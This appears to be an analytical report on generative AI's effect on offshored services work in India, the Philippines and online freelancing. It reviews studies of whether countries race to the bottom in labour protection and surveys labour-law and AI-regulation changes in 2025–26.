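An industrial robot has to be installed in a particular factory, whereas a client in Chicago and its outsourcing company in Manila can both use generative AI over the internet. The client may therefore stop sending the work abroad, or the supplier may do it with fewer people. AI can also make foreign workers more attractive to clients by helping them with English or with a client's unfamiliar systems. In a 2025 study of customer support, an AI assistant raised the number of problems staff solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, and inexperienced staff gained most.

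Online freelancing shows the clearest losses. In *Automation without Borders*, Betai and Chen (2026) studied a marketplace where 91 per cent of transactions cross a border, typically between a client in a rich English-speaking country and a worker in a developing one. For each of more than 2,700 skills, they asked a GPT model 100 times how well generative AI could do the work, and averaged the answers. They then compared contracts for more and less exposed skills before and after the release of ChatGPT. For a skill with average exposure, the number of contracts going to developing countries fell by 34 per cent, while the number going to developed countries did not change. The researchers' slides give two figures for the fall in the value of the work, 43 and 53 per cent, and the lower one fits their other estimates better.

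Freelancers who stayed on the platform got 37 per cent fewer contracts, but each was worth 41 per cent more on average, so their total earnings did not change significantly. Others left, and the top 1 per cent of workers took a much larger share of the jobs. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi freelancers, cites another platform study, by Demirci and colleagues, which found that advertisements for the writing and coding work most open to automation fell by 21 per cent relative to manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Such comparisons can overstate the loss, because if a client spends less on translation and more on video editing, the fall in exposed work and the rise in unexposed work both widen the gap.

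Loosening employment protection could do little for these freelancers, because they generally have none. Clients already owe them no notice or severance, and demand for their work still fell.

In India's large outsourcing industry, hiring has slowed while exports have grown. *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026) covers 13 listed information technology companies. Annual workforce growth at the companies most exposed to AI fell from 8.3 per cent to 3.1 per cent after 2022, while growth at less exposed engineering companies stayed at about 7.7 per cent. With only 13 companies, the estimates are fragile, and the effect on hiring is statistically significant only in the half of the analysis that drops the weaker data.

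The same pattern appears across South Asia, where monthly job listings fell by around 20 per cent in the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence for Development*. Policy Circle's *India's outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom* reports that the Bank also found slower hiring at local affiliates of multinationals and at firms that supply global value chains. Yet Ohnsorge's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2026) reports that India's computer services exports have surged since ChatGPT appeared. The World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update, October 2026* (2026) also reports that business links between South Asian suppliers and American customers grew faster where both were in sectors more exposed to AI. If American companies were taking the work back, exports would probably fall. Indian suppliers seem instead to be selling more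 while hiring fewer people.

The Philippines has more to lose than almost any other country. AMRO, which monitors East and South-East Asian economies, puts outsourcing at 8.2 per cent of the country's GDP and about 64 per cent of its services exports in 2024. So far the industry has kept growing. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan reports that it employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, 3.7 per cent more than the year before. Fortune's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (2026) cites figures from Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, showing employment rising every year since 2016.

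The industry has nevertheless lowered its 2028 target of 2.5 million workers to a best case of 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks the old target was unrealistic because it required growth of 9.6 per cent a year. But *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes export revenue rising while job growth slows, and the outgoing head of the industry association told Newsbytes.PH (*IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push*, 2026) that its strategy no longer centres on adding staff. Punongbayan names another threat to hiring, unrelated to automation. American politicians have proposed a law and new regulations to keep call centres in the United States, and clients may postpone expansion in Manila before any of it takes effect. A rich country that wants to keep jobs can thus restrict offshoring without changing its own labour law.

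Industry totals cannot separate AI's effect on hiring from other influences. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) does so using the timing of firms' software contract reviews. It covers 5,414 multinationals that already used GitHub, Microsoft's platform for managing software code, when Copilot, an AI coding assistant, went on sale to companies in January 2023. Large firms tend to adopt new software when an existing contract comes up for review, and these firms had fixed their review dates before Copilot existed. Firms with early reviews therefore adopted it sooner for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. A year after a review, they were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs.

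Among the 4,509 firms with staff in India, a review reduced technical hiring there by an estimated 6 per cent, against 3 per cent in the firm's home country. But the margin of error for India runs from a fall of about 35 per cent to a rise of about 36 per cent, so Copilot could have moved a lot of work in either direction without the study detecting it. The data end in June 2025, and until then Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions. Tools that do more of the work on their own may have different effects.

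### Do dismissal rules slow automation or speed it up?

Suppose an employee costs 100 a year, software that does the same job costs 80 a year, and dismissing the employee costs 50 in severance and legal fees. Replacing the employee saves 20 a year, so the firm needs two and a half years to recover the cost of dismissal. It may prefer to wait until the employee leaves, in which case employment protection slows automation.

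The same rule can speed up automation when the firm has a vacancy. Suppose the firm expects to keep a new employee for five years and sees a 50% chance of having to dismiss them at the end. The expected dismissal cost is 25, or 5 a year, which raises the cost of a new employee from 100 to 105 a year. If software costs 102 a year, the firm buys the software, although it would have hired the person without the rule. Strict dismissal rules can therefore protect people who have jobs while making it harder for job seekers to get hired.

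Collective labour rights give companies another reason to automate. Workers have bargaining power over a company that has sunk money into a factory, and economists call the use of that power holdup. Machines weaken that power, so the company may buy them even if they are no cheaper than labour. Presidente (2023), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, compared developing and advanced economies and found more investment in robots where institutions were friendlier to labour. The link was stronger in industries with large costs that firms cannot recover, as the holdup explanation predicts.

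Labour regulation may also change which jobs firms automate. *Technology and Labor Regulations* (Alesina, Battisti and Zeira, 2018) argues that such regulation raises the pay of low-skilled workers relative to high-skilled ones, which gives firms more reason to automate low-skilled work and less reason to automate high-skilled work. Data on capital, productivity and patents broadly support this. The trade study by Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers uses similar reasoning when it takes a country's earlier labour costs to help predict how many robots its industries would adopt.

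By contrast, *Employment Protection, Technology Choice, and Worker Allocation* (Bartelsman, Gautier and de Wind, 2016) found that risky, innovative industries were smaller in countries with strict employment protection. A firm that tries an uncertain technology may need to cut staff if the technology fails, and strict rules make failure more expensive. This finding is compatible with the robot studies, because replacing a well-paid welder with a proven machine is a safe way to save on labour, while reorganising a company around a new technology is risky. Adopting generative AI can be safe or risky, depending on the task and how well the firm already knows what the software can do.

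Evidence on AI itself suggests that firms cut jobs more by hiring less than by dismissing people, at least at first. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot cut technical hiring by 29 per cent at firms that adopted it because of a review, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 per cent, while departures did not rise. These firms employ 38 per cent of American programmers, most of whom an employer can dismiss at little cost, so strict dismissal law cannot be the main reason they hired less. Large companies lose staff all the time and can shrink a team by not replacing them.

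Raymond and Dillon cite research showing that automation in the Netherlands displaced people already in work, while robots in Germany mainly reduced opportunities for young people entering the labour market. Both countries have fairly strict dismissal rules, so the rules alone do not determine which workers automation harms.

### Loosening the rules to keep jobs

Abolishing the dismissal cost in the example above would put the existing employee at greater risk, because the firm could immediately save 20 a year by switching to software. New employees would become cheaper by 5 a year, but this would lead the firm to fill a vacancy instead of automating it only if the software cost between 100 and 105. At 80, the firm would automate the vacancy with or without the rule. As AI gets cheaper, dismissal costs have less influence on whether a firm automates. If the software cost 30, the firm would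 recover the dismissal cost in less than nine months, so keeping the rule would not protect the existing employee for long.

The holdup argument is a better case for loosening the rules, but it applies more to collective labour rights than to employment protection. If unions' bargaining power drives companies to automate, weakening it might save some jobs. This is more plausible for a car plant than for an office, because a company that rents its software and office space has less capital tied up that workers could use as leverage. Many of the office jobs most exposed to AI also have no union.

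Making translators easier to dismiss might help the Philippines win contracts that clients would otherwise have placed in India, but it will not bring back a contract that a client in Chicago has given to software. Winning work through weaker protection would be the start of a race to the bottom, and competition for the remaining contracts could become fiercer as AI reduces their number.

None of these studies examines whether governments respond to lost jobs by weakening labour protection. Faber and the Colombian researchers compare areas or industries within one country, where national labour law is largely the same, so their results would look much the same either way. Comparisons between countries include differences in law, but it is hard to tell from them whether the protection or the robots came first. The countries in Presidente's study that protect labour more may have more robots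 as a result, or workers there may have demanded protection because they expected robots.

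## Cross-country statistics on the race to the bottom

Researchers have scored labour protection worldwide, year by year, so they can check whether governments respond to each other's cuts. Two 2013 studies concluded from such scores that governments undercut each other. Later studies have found much less evidence of this. They look at different kinds of protection and competition, and the method also makes it easy to mistake a worldwide decline in protection for a race to the bottom.

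### How to tell whether countries follow each other

The usual method compares each country's labour rights score with its competitors' average score, which economists call a spatial lag. Some competitors matter more than others, so each gets a weight. Suppose a country has three competitors that produce 50, 30 and 20 per cent of their combined GDP and score 20, 30 and 25 for labour rights. Their GDP-weighted average is 24. If the largest competitor's score drops from 20 to 16, the average drops to 22.

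The researcher then uses several years of data to estimate an equation of this form:

country's score = *ρ* × competitors' average + *φ* × its own score last year + effects of income, democracy and other characteristics

The key number is *ρ*, which measures how a country's labour-rights score moves with its competitors' average. If *ρ* is 0.4, a 2-point drop in that average goes with a 0.8-point drop at home. If it is zero, the country does not respond to its competitors, and if it is negative, the country strengthens labour rights when they weaken theirs. A positive *ρ* means that labour standards are strategic complements, but standards can rise together as well as fall, so evidence of a race to the bottom must also show that scores were falling.

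Choosing weights means making an assumption about which countries a government watches. GDP weights imply that it watches large economies, while weights based on exports imply that a shirt exporter watches other shirt exporters. If the weights are wrong, the average includes countries that are not competitors and may hide a real race among a few close competitors.

Peru and Colombia may also react to each other, in which case a correlation between their scores does not reveal how strongly either reacts. Researchers therefore look for something that changes labour rights in Colombia without directly affecting those in Peru, such as the ideology of Colombia's government. If labour rights improve in Colombia after it elects a left-wing government, and then improve in Peru, Peru is probably following Colombia. This reasoning fails if the same shift in political mood affected both countries, as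 often happens among neighbours.

Common causes are the hardest problem. A debt crisis, or a change in what economists advise, can weaken labour rights in dozens of countries at once. Their scores would fall together even if no government was reacting to the others.

### How researchers score labour rights

Most of these studies use an index of collective labour rights that Mosley and Uno (2007) introduced in *Racing to the bottom or climbing to the top?*. It lists 37 kinds of violation, covering the freedom to organise, the right to form and join unions, other union activities, collective bargaining, strikes, and rights in export processing zones (industrial areas with special rules for exporters). Twenty-one concern the law, such as a statute that lets an industry limit strikes, and the other 16 are violations that governments or employers commit in practice.

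Mosley and Uno looked for violations in the US State Department's human rights reports, the reports of two ILO committees, and an annual survey by the international trade union confederation. For each country and year, they recorded which kinds of violation had occurred, weighting some more heavily on experts' advice. Higher scores mean better protection. Laws can score up to 28.5 and practices up to 27.5, and the average total for developing countries is 25.7. Good laws are a poor guide to what happens in workplaces, since the correlation between the two scores is only 0.2.

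The index counts each type of violation once, however often it occurs, so a country where the police arrest one union organiser can score the same as a country where they arrest hundreds. It also relies on people reporting violations, so practices may appear to worsen only because workers have become freer to complain. Because the index covers only collective labour rights, a government could halve severance pay or abolish unemployment benefit without changing its score.

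Mosley and Uno found that, in 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002, more foreign direct investment was associated with better collective labour rights, while trade competition was associated with worse ones. Im and McLaren object that most research of this kind ignores other factors that might affect both investment and rights. For example, a new pro-business government might restrict unions and cut company taxes. Investment would then rise as rights fell, even if investors cared only about the taxes.

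### Competition for investment

In a 2011 working paper covering 148 countries from 1985 to 2002, Davies and Vadlamannati were the first to estimate how far labour rights in one country follow those elsewhere. They gave competing countries with larger GDPs more weight because large markets attract investors, so a change in a large country's rules should move more investment than the same change in a small country's.

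The estimate of *ρ* is 0.41, so a fall of one standard deviation (2.4 points) in the competitors' average goes with a fall of about 1 point at home, or 3.8 per cent of the average score. Weighting competitors by income per person gives a fall of 6.1 per cent, and weighting them by openness to trade gives 2.5 per cent.

Enforcement responded more than laws did to declines in other countries. With GDP weights, practices fell by 3 per cent when practices elsewhere fell by one standard deviation, while laws showed no significant response. With the other two sets of weights, laws fell by a little over 2 per cent. Davies and Vadlamannati suggest that governments keep respectable laws to avoid foreign criticism and compete by not enforcing them. If so, checking only laws under an international agreement would miss most of the competition.

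The response came mainly from countries whose labour rights were already weak. In the weaker half of the sample, the overall score fell by 5.1 per cent. In the stronger half, only practices responded to other countries in that half, by 0.8 per cent. Latin America showed the clearest pattern. In the Middle East and North Africa only practices responded, and in Europe and sub-Saharan Africa no measure did. In Asia, labour rights seemed to move in the opposite direction to competitors', but this result disappeared without China and India in the sample. The published version, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, covers 135 countries over 17 years and again finds the strongest competition among developing countries with weak standards.

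On average, both laws and practices worsened during these years, so Davies and Vadlamannati conclude that the race was to the bottom. They argue that laws should have improved if workers had instead seen better rights abroad and demanded the same.

The GDP weights create a serious weakness in the estimate. Each country's competitors' average covers every other country in the sample, and leaving out a small economy such as Peru or Bolivia barely changes it, so the average is almost identical for most countries. In effect, the study compares each country with a single world average that has one value a year and fell over the period. Anything else that weakened labour rights in many countries at once would have produced much the same result.

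The standard solution is to compare countries only within the same year, which removes whatever affected all of them. When Davies and Vadlamannati did this, *ρ* changed from 0.41 to −5.8. They correctly explain that the negative figure is largely a product of how the averages are calculated. Within a single year, the competitors' averages differ only because each leaves out one country's own score, so a country with strong rights automatically has a slightly lower competitors' average. But this also means that the positive estimate depends on changes over time that countries had in common.

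The main results allow instead for a steady trend, which would not capture a sudden worldwide change. The estimated trend in labour rights is a fall of about 0.3 points a year without the competitors' average in the equation, but a slight rise with it. Adding the average therefore means attributing to competition a decline that was previously attributed to the passage of time, and the data give little basis for choosing between the two explanations.

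The estimate of *ρ* is also improbably large. Each country's score depends heavily on its own score the year before (*φ* is about 0.75), so cuts persist while countries go on reacting to each other. If both estimates were exactly right, a shared fall of 1 point would grow to about 1.3 points after a year and more than 3 points after five, and would keep growing until no protection was left. The fall would fade only if *ρ* were below about 0.25, which is within the study's margin of error.

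Davies and Vadlamannati reply to the objection that a common trend could explain their results. Laws and practices followed similar trends, as did countries with weak and strong rights, yet the results differ between laws and practices and between the two groups of countries. A common trend alone should have affected them all alike. This is a reasonable argument that the statistics reflect more than a trend, but it does not establish that competition for investors was the cause, since a debt crisis could also do the most damage where rights were already weak.

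### Dismissal rules and investors

The other study from 2013, Olney's *A race to the bottom?*, examined employment protection. It reports that looser dismissal rules increase foreign direct investment, especially the most mobile types, and that countries undercut each other's rules. Kamata (2020), in *Labor Market Flexibility and Inward Foreign Direct Investment*, explains that Olney used data on 26 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and measured investment by the sales of American companies' foreign affiliates. The evidence of undercutting is a correlation between a country's dismissal rules and its neighbours'. Shared recessions and political trends could also produce that correlation, so this finding is less secure than the one about investment.

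Kamata tested the effect of employment protection on foreign investment again, using data from 51 countries up to 2015. Kamata measured protection with an OECD score from 0 to 6 for the rules on dismissing individual permanent employees. When a country's score was 1 per cent lower, its stock of foreign investment the following year was about 1.2 per cent higher. Kamata also cites research by Beata Javorcik and Mariana Spatareanu on individual investments among 19 European countries, which found more investment where rules were more flexible than in the investor's own country.

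The size of the effect is uncertain, with Kamata's estimates ranging from about 0.5 to 3.5 per cent depending on the method. The highest comes from predicting dismissal rules from union membership and the share of workers covered by collective agreements. This method works only if unions influence investors only through those rules. Kamata argues that unions have little direct control over how multinationals employ people, but in Im and McLaren's model firms avoid countries because unions there can claim more of the profits.

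The effect appears mainly in the 24 countries that had joined the OECD by 1985. In the other 27, which include India, Indonesia and Mexico, Kamata found no clear link between dismissal rules and investment. A race among those countries could therefore reduce workers' protection without bringing in any investment.

### Competition for export markets

Governments also compete to sell abroad. In 2018 the political scientist Zhiyuan Wang found that countries follow the labour practices of others with similar exports. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, tested this again after identifying five problems that such research has to solve:

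1. A race to the bottom predicts what governments do when their competitors weaken labour rights, but earlier studies mixed weakening with strengthening. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi keep only cases in which the competitors' average had fallen since the year before.
2. Wang sorted exports into ten broad groups, one of which contains both cork products and steel. The new study uses a more detailed level of the same classification.
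3. The volume of exports matters as well as the type. Cambodia has good reason to watch labour practices in China, but China has little reason to watch Cambodia. The study therefore gives more weight to competitors that sell a larger share of the world's exports of the same products.
4. Researchers usually make each country's weights add up to the same total. This implies that North Korea is under as much competitive pressure as South Korea, so the study uses weights that can add up to different totals.
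5. Influence runs both ways. The study uses competitors' practices from the previous year and predicts them from how democratic those countries were and the ideology of their governments.

They applied this design to two sets of scores for union rights in practice. One is Mosley's data for 137 countries from 1985 to 2002. The other covers 144 countries from 1994 to 2010 but has only five levels, from no protection to full protection. In the first set, countries lowered protection very slightly when their competitors did, while in the second they raised it slightly. In both cases the margin of error was far larger than the estimate, so neither estimate can be distinguished from zero.

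Most of their alternative tests led to the same conclusion. They tried a finer product classification, left out export volumes, dropped democracies from the sample, and looked only at low- and middle-income countries. They also allowed for labour practices in importing countries, since importers may raise their suppliers' standards, as Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash argued in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (2009). They did find weak signs of a race in one test, which used the ten broad product groups. This suggests that Wang's result may have come partly from treating countries as competitors when they sold different things.

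These results make a strong, general race to the bottom in union rights among exporters unlikely. A race among a few close competitors, such as garment exporters, might still not show up in an average over more than a hundred countries. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also suggest that governments may respond differently to the same pressure. When a competitor weakens labour rights, one government might do the same, while another tries to move into better products and improves conditions. These responses would cancel out in the statistics, although workers in the first country would be worse off.

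The study also looks for regulatory chill by testing whether governments improve labour practices after their competitors improve theirs. If so, some of the governments that fail to improve are presumably waiting for their competitors to go first. The researchers found no such response. But their test can detect chill only if some competitors improve. If every government is holding back because the others are, there are no improvements to follow. The test also covers only union rights, not the newer protections that AI may call for.

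### Does foreign investment weaken labour rights?

Im and McLaren used Mosley's scores for 1985 to 2002 to test whether globalisation itself weakens labour rights. They found that rights did not weaken more in countries where foreign investment had grown more. Most countries did have more foreign investment and weaker labour rights in 2000 than in 1990, which on its own could suggest a race to the bottom. Their main comparison controls for worldwide changes from year to year, so it avoids the central weakness of Davies and Vadlamannati's study.

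They also counted how many other countries were competing for investment from the same sources, about 100 on average. This roughly tests their model's prediction that rights weaken as more countries become possible hosts for multinationals. Again they found no significant overall effect.

A simple comparison of investment and rights can mislead, because a change of government may affect both. To deal with this, Im and McLaren predicted each country's investment from events elsewhere. For example, if French companies were a country's main investors at the start, a worldwide expansion of French investment should bring that country more money whatever its own government does. The prediction was very poor. Its F statistic, a standard measure of strength, was 0.16 in the 2021 draft, while researchers usually want at least 10. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the corrected estimate, and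 the finding of little effect depends on the simple comparison.

A few extreme cases can also make the relationship estimated in that comparison look weaker than it is for the other countries. In at least one case, the stock of foreign investment was 24 times the country's annual GDP, whereas the average was 38 per cent.

The prediction worked better when Im and McLaren also accounted for the distance to a country's competitors. More investment was then associated with stronger labour rights in countries with nearby competitors, and with weaker rights in countries with distant ones. A race to the bottom should produce the opposite pattern, since companies can switch more easily between neighbouring countries. The result also fits badly with Olney's finding that neighbours undercut each other, although Olney studied dismissal rules and Im and McLaren studied collective labour rights.

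### Rights that cost employers money at once

The type of labour right may matter a great deal. Messerschmidt and Janz (2020), in *Unravelling the 'race to the bottom' argument*, point out that a right to strike costs an employer nothing until workers use it, while overtime pay and severance cost money as soon as the law requires them. A government that wants both investors and a good reputation could therefore strengthen the first kind of right and weaken the second. They cite research by Victoria Murillo showing that Colombia and Guatemala in the early 1990s, and Panama in the late 1990s, improved collective labour rights while loosening the rules on working conditions.

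In a 2023 study in *World Development*, Messerschmidt and Janz tested the idea of a race to the bottom using a University of Cambridge database that scores 40 features of labour law between 0 and 1. Their sample covers up to 75 developing countries from 1982 to 2010. After years with larger inflows of foreign investment, laws on unions and strikes tended to be stronger, while laws on dismissal, working hours and employment contracts tended to be weaker.

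The pattern supports the argument, but the effects are tiny. If investment inflows doubled as a share of GDP, the score for dismissal, hours and contracts would fall by about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, and even a tenfold increase would lower it by only about 0.01. The data cover only laws, so they would not show whether a government had kept its overtime rules but stopped enforcing them.

The Cambridge scores also cast doubt on the direction of the supposed race. On average, every type of legal protection that Messerschmidt and Janz measured improved in developing countries between 1980 and 2010, whereas Mosley's data show collective labour law getting worse between 1985 and 2002. The correlation between the Cambridge scores and Mosley's scores for law is only 0.25. The two differ partly because the Cambridge scores also cover dismissal and working time. Still, Davies and Vadlamannati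 inferred a race to the bottom from the downward trend in their index, and with another index they might have inferred a race to the top, at least in law.

### Why the studies disagree

Davies and Vadlamannati disagree with Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi even though both pairs used Mosley's scores for the same years, which makes this disagreement the most puzzling. Separating falls from rises does not explain it, because Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi still found no evidence of a race to the bottom when they put the rises back into their data. Replacing their controls for five-year periods with a steady trend like the one Davies and Vadlamannati used does not resolve the disagreement either.

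The studies also differ in which countries they count as competitors. Davies and Vadlamannati treated large economies as the main competitors, whereas Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi chose countries that sell the same products. Competition for factories could in theory weaken labour rights even if competition for customers does not. Davies and Vadlamannati also compared countries' scores in the same year, so any shock that hits many countries at once looks like imitation. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi reduced this problem by comparing a country's score with its competitors' scores from the year before. The GDP-weighted average follows the world trend closely, so common shocks probably explain a good part of Davies and Vadlamannati's result.

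The results on dismissal rules come from different data and do not conflict with the absence of a race in union rights. Several studies agree that investors in rich countries seem to prefer looser dismissal rules. The evidence that governments loosen those rules because other governments have done so is much weaker and depends mainly on Olney's correlation between neighbours.

*Labour Rights Violations, Exports and Income Per Capita* (Carrere, Olarreaga and Reverdy, 2026) finds that specialising in industries with many labour rights violations has a negative impact that is stronger in middle-income countries than in low-income ones. If governments accepted this finding, they would have less reason to compete by tolerating abuses.

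### Newer data and AI

*Do Labor Provisions in Trade Agreements Improve Labor Rights?* (Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso, 2026) extends the data to 2021, covering labour rights in law and in practice in 105 developing countries from 1995. It examines the effect of trade agreements, however, rather than competition between governments. Im and McLaren's study appeared in the *Journal of Development Economics* in 2026, but their 2021 draft uses labour rights data that end in 2002. All of these data end before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

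Adding data from more recent years would not be enough, because most of these studies identify competitors by the size of their economies or by the goods they export. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's trade classification covers only goods, so it would match the Philippines with countries that export similar manufactures. But India is the competitor that matters to a Philippine government worried about AI's effect on call centres. A useful test would weight countries by the office services they sell and by how much of that work AI can do.

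None of these studies tests whether governments cut unemployment benefit or retraining allowances because competing countries have cut theirs, so the existing statistics cannot confirm or contradict the prediction by Felbermayr and colleagues that governments have no reason to match their neighbours' benefits.

AI may also make governments compete harder for the employers that remain. Detecting that would take many years of annual scores, and there are only about four since ChatGPT's release. For now, the better evidence is the labour laws governments have passed since then and the reasons they gave for them.

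## What governments have done to labour law in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 India and Argentina made dismissal easier or cheaper, and neither government gave AI as a reason. When politicians in Washington and Brussels talked about competing in AI, they mostly used the argument to loosen rules on AI systems. Other governments strengthened labour protection, sometimes because of how employers were using AI.

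| Change | Date | What it means for workers | AI among the reasons? | Rival country named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's labour codes | Passed 2019–20, in force 21 November 2025 | More employers can dismiss staff without permission, but more workers get social security | No | No |
| Argentina's Law 27802 | Published 6 March 2026 | Tighter limits on severance claims and strikes | No, only technological change in general | No, apart from a regional comparison of company tax |
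| EU delay to AI rules | Adopted 29 June 2026 | Safeguards on AI in hiring and management start 16 months late | Yes, as an industry to promote | No |
| US ban on state AI laws | Passed by the House in May 2025, never enacted | States could not have enforced their own AI rules for ten years | Yes, as an industry to promote | China |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Adopted 2024, national laws due 2 December 2026 | Platform workers can ask a person to review major automated decisions | Yes, as a way of managing workers | No |
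| Britain's Employment Rights Act | Passed December 2025 | Protection against unfair dismissal starts after six months instead of two years | No | No |
| Beijing arbitration ruling | Published December 2025 | Switching to AI did not justify a dismissal | Yes, as the employer's reason for the dismissal | No |

### India and Argentina

India's four labour codes replaced 29 older laws. Employers with 100 or more workers used to need the government's permission to lay off staff. The threshold is now 300, according to Reuters' *India's new labour codes* (2025), so a factory with 250 workers can replace 50 of them with machines without permission. Larger employers still need permission, and must also give three months' notice or pay wages for that period instead.

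AI displacement cannot explain the new threshold. A 2019 version of the bill kept the threshold at 100, according to PRS Legislative Research, an Indian organisation that tracks legislation. The Hindu reports that Parliament passed the final version, with the higher figure, in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. The old permission rule also covered only factories, mines and plantations, so it did not protect staff in call centres and software companies, whose jobs are among the most exposed to generative AI.

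The government decided separately, five years later, to bring the codes into force. In the Ministry of Labour & Employment's *Government Announces Implementation of Four Labour Codes* (2025), it cited the age of the existing laws, many of them from the 1930s to the 1950s, and the burden of complying with them. It wanted a more "competitive and self-reliant nation" and noted that most major economies had already updated their rules, but it named no rival. The announcement lists benefits for information technology workers but does not mention AI. It also omits the new layoff threshold, probably the most contested change in the package, so official reasons are an incomplete guide to why a government acted.

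The codes give workers some new protections. All workers are now entitled to a minimum wage and a written letter of appointment. Delivery and ride-hailing platforms must pay 1 to 2 per cent of their turnover towards social security for the people who work through them, capped at 5 per cent of what they pay those people. Employers must also pay 15 days' wages into a re-skilling fund for each worker they make redundant, as the compliance firm Lawrbit explains. But unions must give 14 days' notice of a strike, and labour inspectors are to focus on advice rather than punishment, which could weaken compliance with all the new rights. The codes may well leave a delivery rider better protected but a machinist in a 200-person factory less protected than before.

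Argentina's reform goes further. The *Ley de Modernización Laboral*, as published in the Boletín Oficial, the official gazette, keeps the basic severance formula of one month's pay for each year of service. It leaves the thirteenth-month bonus and holiday pay out of the calculation and rules out almost all other compensation claims over the dismissal. Contractors who issue invoices are no longer legally presumed to be employees. The newspaper El Cronista reports that employers and workers may also agree on days of up to 12 hours, and that strikers must maintain 75 per cent of normal service in essential activities and 50 per cent in a wider group of activities.

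The law also creates severance funds. Each month, large companies pay 1 per cent of wages into their own account, and smaller ones pay 2.5 per cent. They can use the money only for the costs of ending employment. The government's original bill would have set the rate at 3 per cent and cut employers' state pension contributions by 3 percentage points in return, so public money would have covered much of the cost of dismissals.

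Such a fund makes occasional dismissals easier to afford but does little for a company that wants to replace many people at once. A large company with 100 employees, each earning 1,000 a month, would pay in 12,000 a year. Someone with ten years' service would be owed 10,000, so a year's contributions would cover about one such dismissal. If the company replaced half its staff with software, it would soon empty the account and have to pay the rest itself, so severance would still slow the replacement.

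In the message that accompanied its bill to Congress, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Mensaje* (2025), Argentina's government blamed stagnant formal employment on lawsuits, high costs and labour rules designed for the industry of the 1970s. A statement from the president's office, printed by El Cronista, also referred to "profound" economic and technological change but did not mention AI. In the message, the government appealed to regional competition only to justify lower company tax. It could easily have made the same argument about severance but did not, which is mild evidence that its reasons for changing labour law were domestic, although it repeatedly mentioned competitiveness and investment.

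Argentina's unions have fought the law in court. The main confederation, the CGT, won an order suspending 81 of the law's articles, but a federal judge later lifted the order, El Cronista reported. The regional newspaper La Voz de San Justo described the law as in force while the case continued. A dataset that recorded only the law's publication date would not show the weeks when much of the reform did not apply.

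### Europe's delay

The European Union's AI Act classes some software used in employment as high-risk, including systems that rank job applicants or help decide whom to promote or dismiss. Companies that supply or use these systems will have to meet requirements such as human oversight. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) confirms that the postponement covers employment uses.

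Ministers presented the change as a step towards "a more competitive European Union", in the words of a Cypriot minister quoted in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The release names no rival country, but it cites Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which compares Europe with the United States and China throughout.

There was also a practical reason for the delay. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following agreed technical standards, but the bodies writing these standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated. Enforcing the rules on time would have left employers and software suppliers unsure what the law required. Raposo, who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains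 in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment delayed the rules but changed little else.

European workers must wait longer for a new right, but they have not lost one they were already using. The delay looks more like regulatory chill than a race to the bottom, but only partly, because it also stems from missing standards, which have nothing to do with fear of losing business. In any case, it has little effect on AI displacement, because the postponed rules govern how employers use software to choose whom to hire or dismiss and would not prevent them from replacing a whole department with software.

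### Mutually assured deregulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) makes the best-developed argument that competition over AI weakens regulation. It describes a belief it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", that a country must give up safety oversight of AI to keep a rival from getting ahead. If every major power reasons this way, each removes its safeguards because of the others, and all become less safe.

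Most of the evidence is American. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. Senator Ted Cruz wanted to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI complained that a patchwork of state rules would undermine American leadership, and Google asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models. The ban did not become law, but in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

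Abiri sees a similar pattern in China, though the evidence is weaker because the government deliberates in private. China's draft 2023 rules on generative AI required companies to obtain a licence before offering a service. The final rules dropped this blanket requirement but kept security assessments and strict content controls. The government probably made the change partly to support Chinese companies, but the published rules cannot show how far fear of the United States motivated that support.

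The belief in sacrificing regulation to get ahead in AI depends on three assumptions, all of which Abiri disputes. The first is that a lead in AI lasts, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. The second is that rules slow innovation, but clear ones can reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. The third is that moving faster makes a country safer, but weaker oversight also makes it easier for enemies to obtain dangerous capabilities. The shrinking performance gap is good evidence that a lead is short, but it does not show that a short lead is worthless, and a government in a hurry would argue that even a short lead is worth having.

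If Abiri is right, a government that deregulates harms its own country even if its rival does not follow, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. The government would be misjudging its interests, and better information might change its mind without a treaty or penalty. However, Abiri also thinks the mistaken belief that deregulation serves the country survives because it suits technology companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story, and information alone will not change those incentives.

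The argument is about AI safety, and most of it does not apply to labour law. Long notice periods for translators do not slow a laboratory training a new model, so a government racing China has no obvious reason to shorten them. The United States also has few dismissal rules it could weaken.

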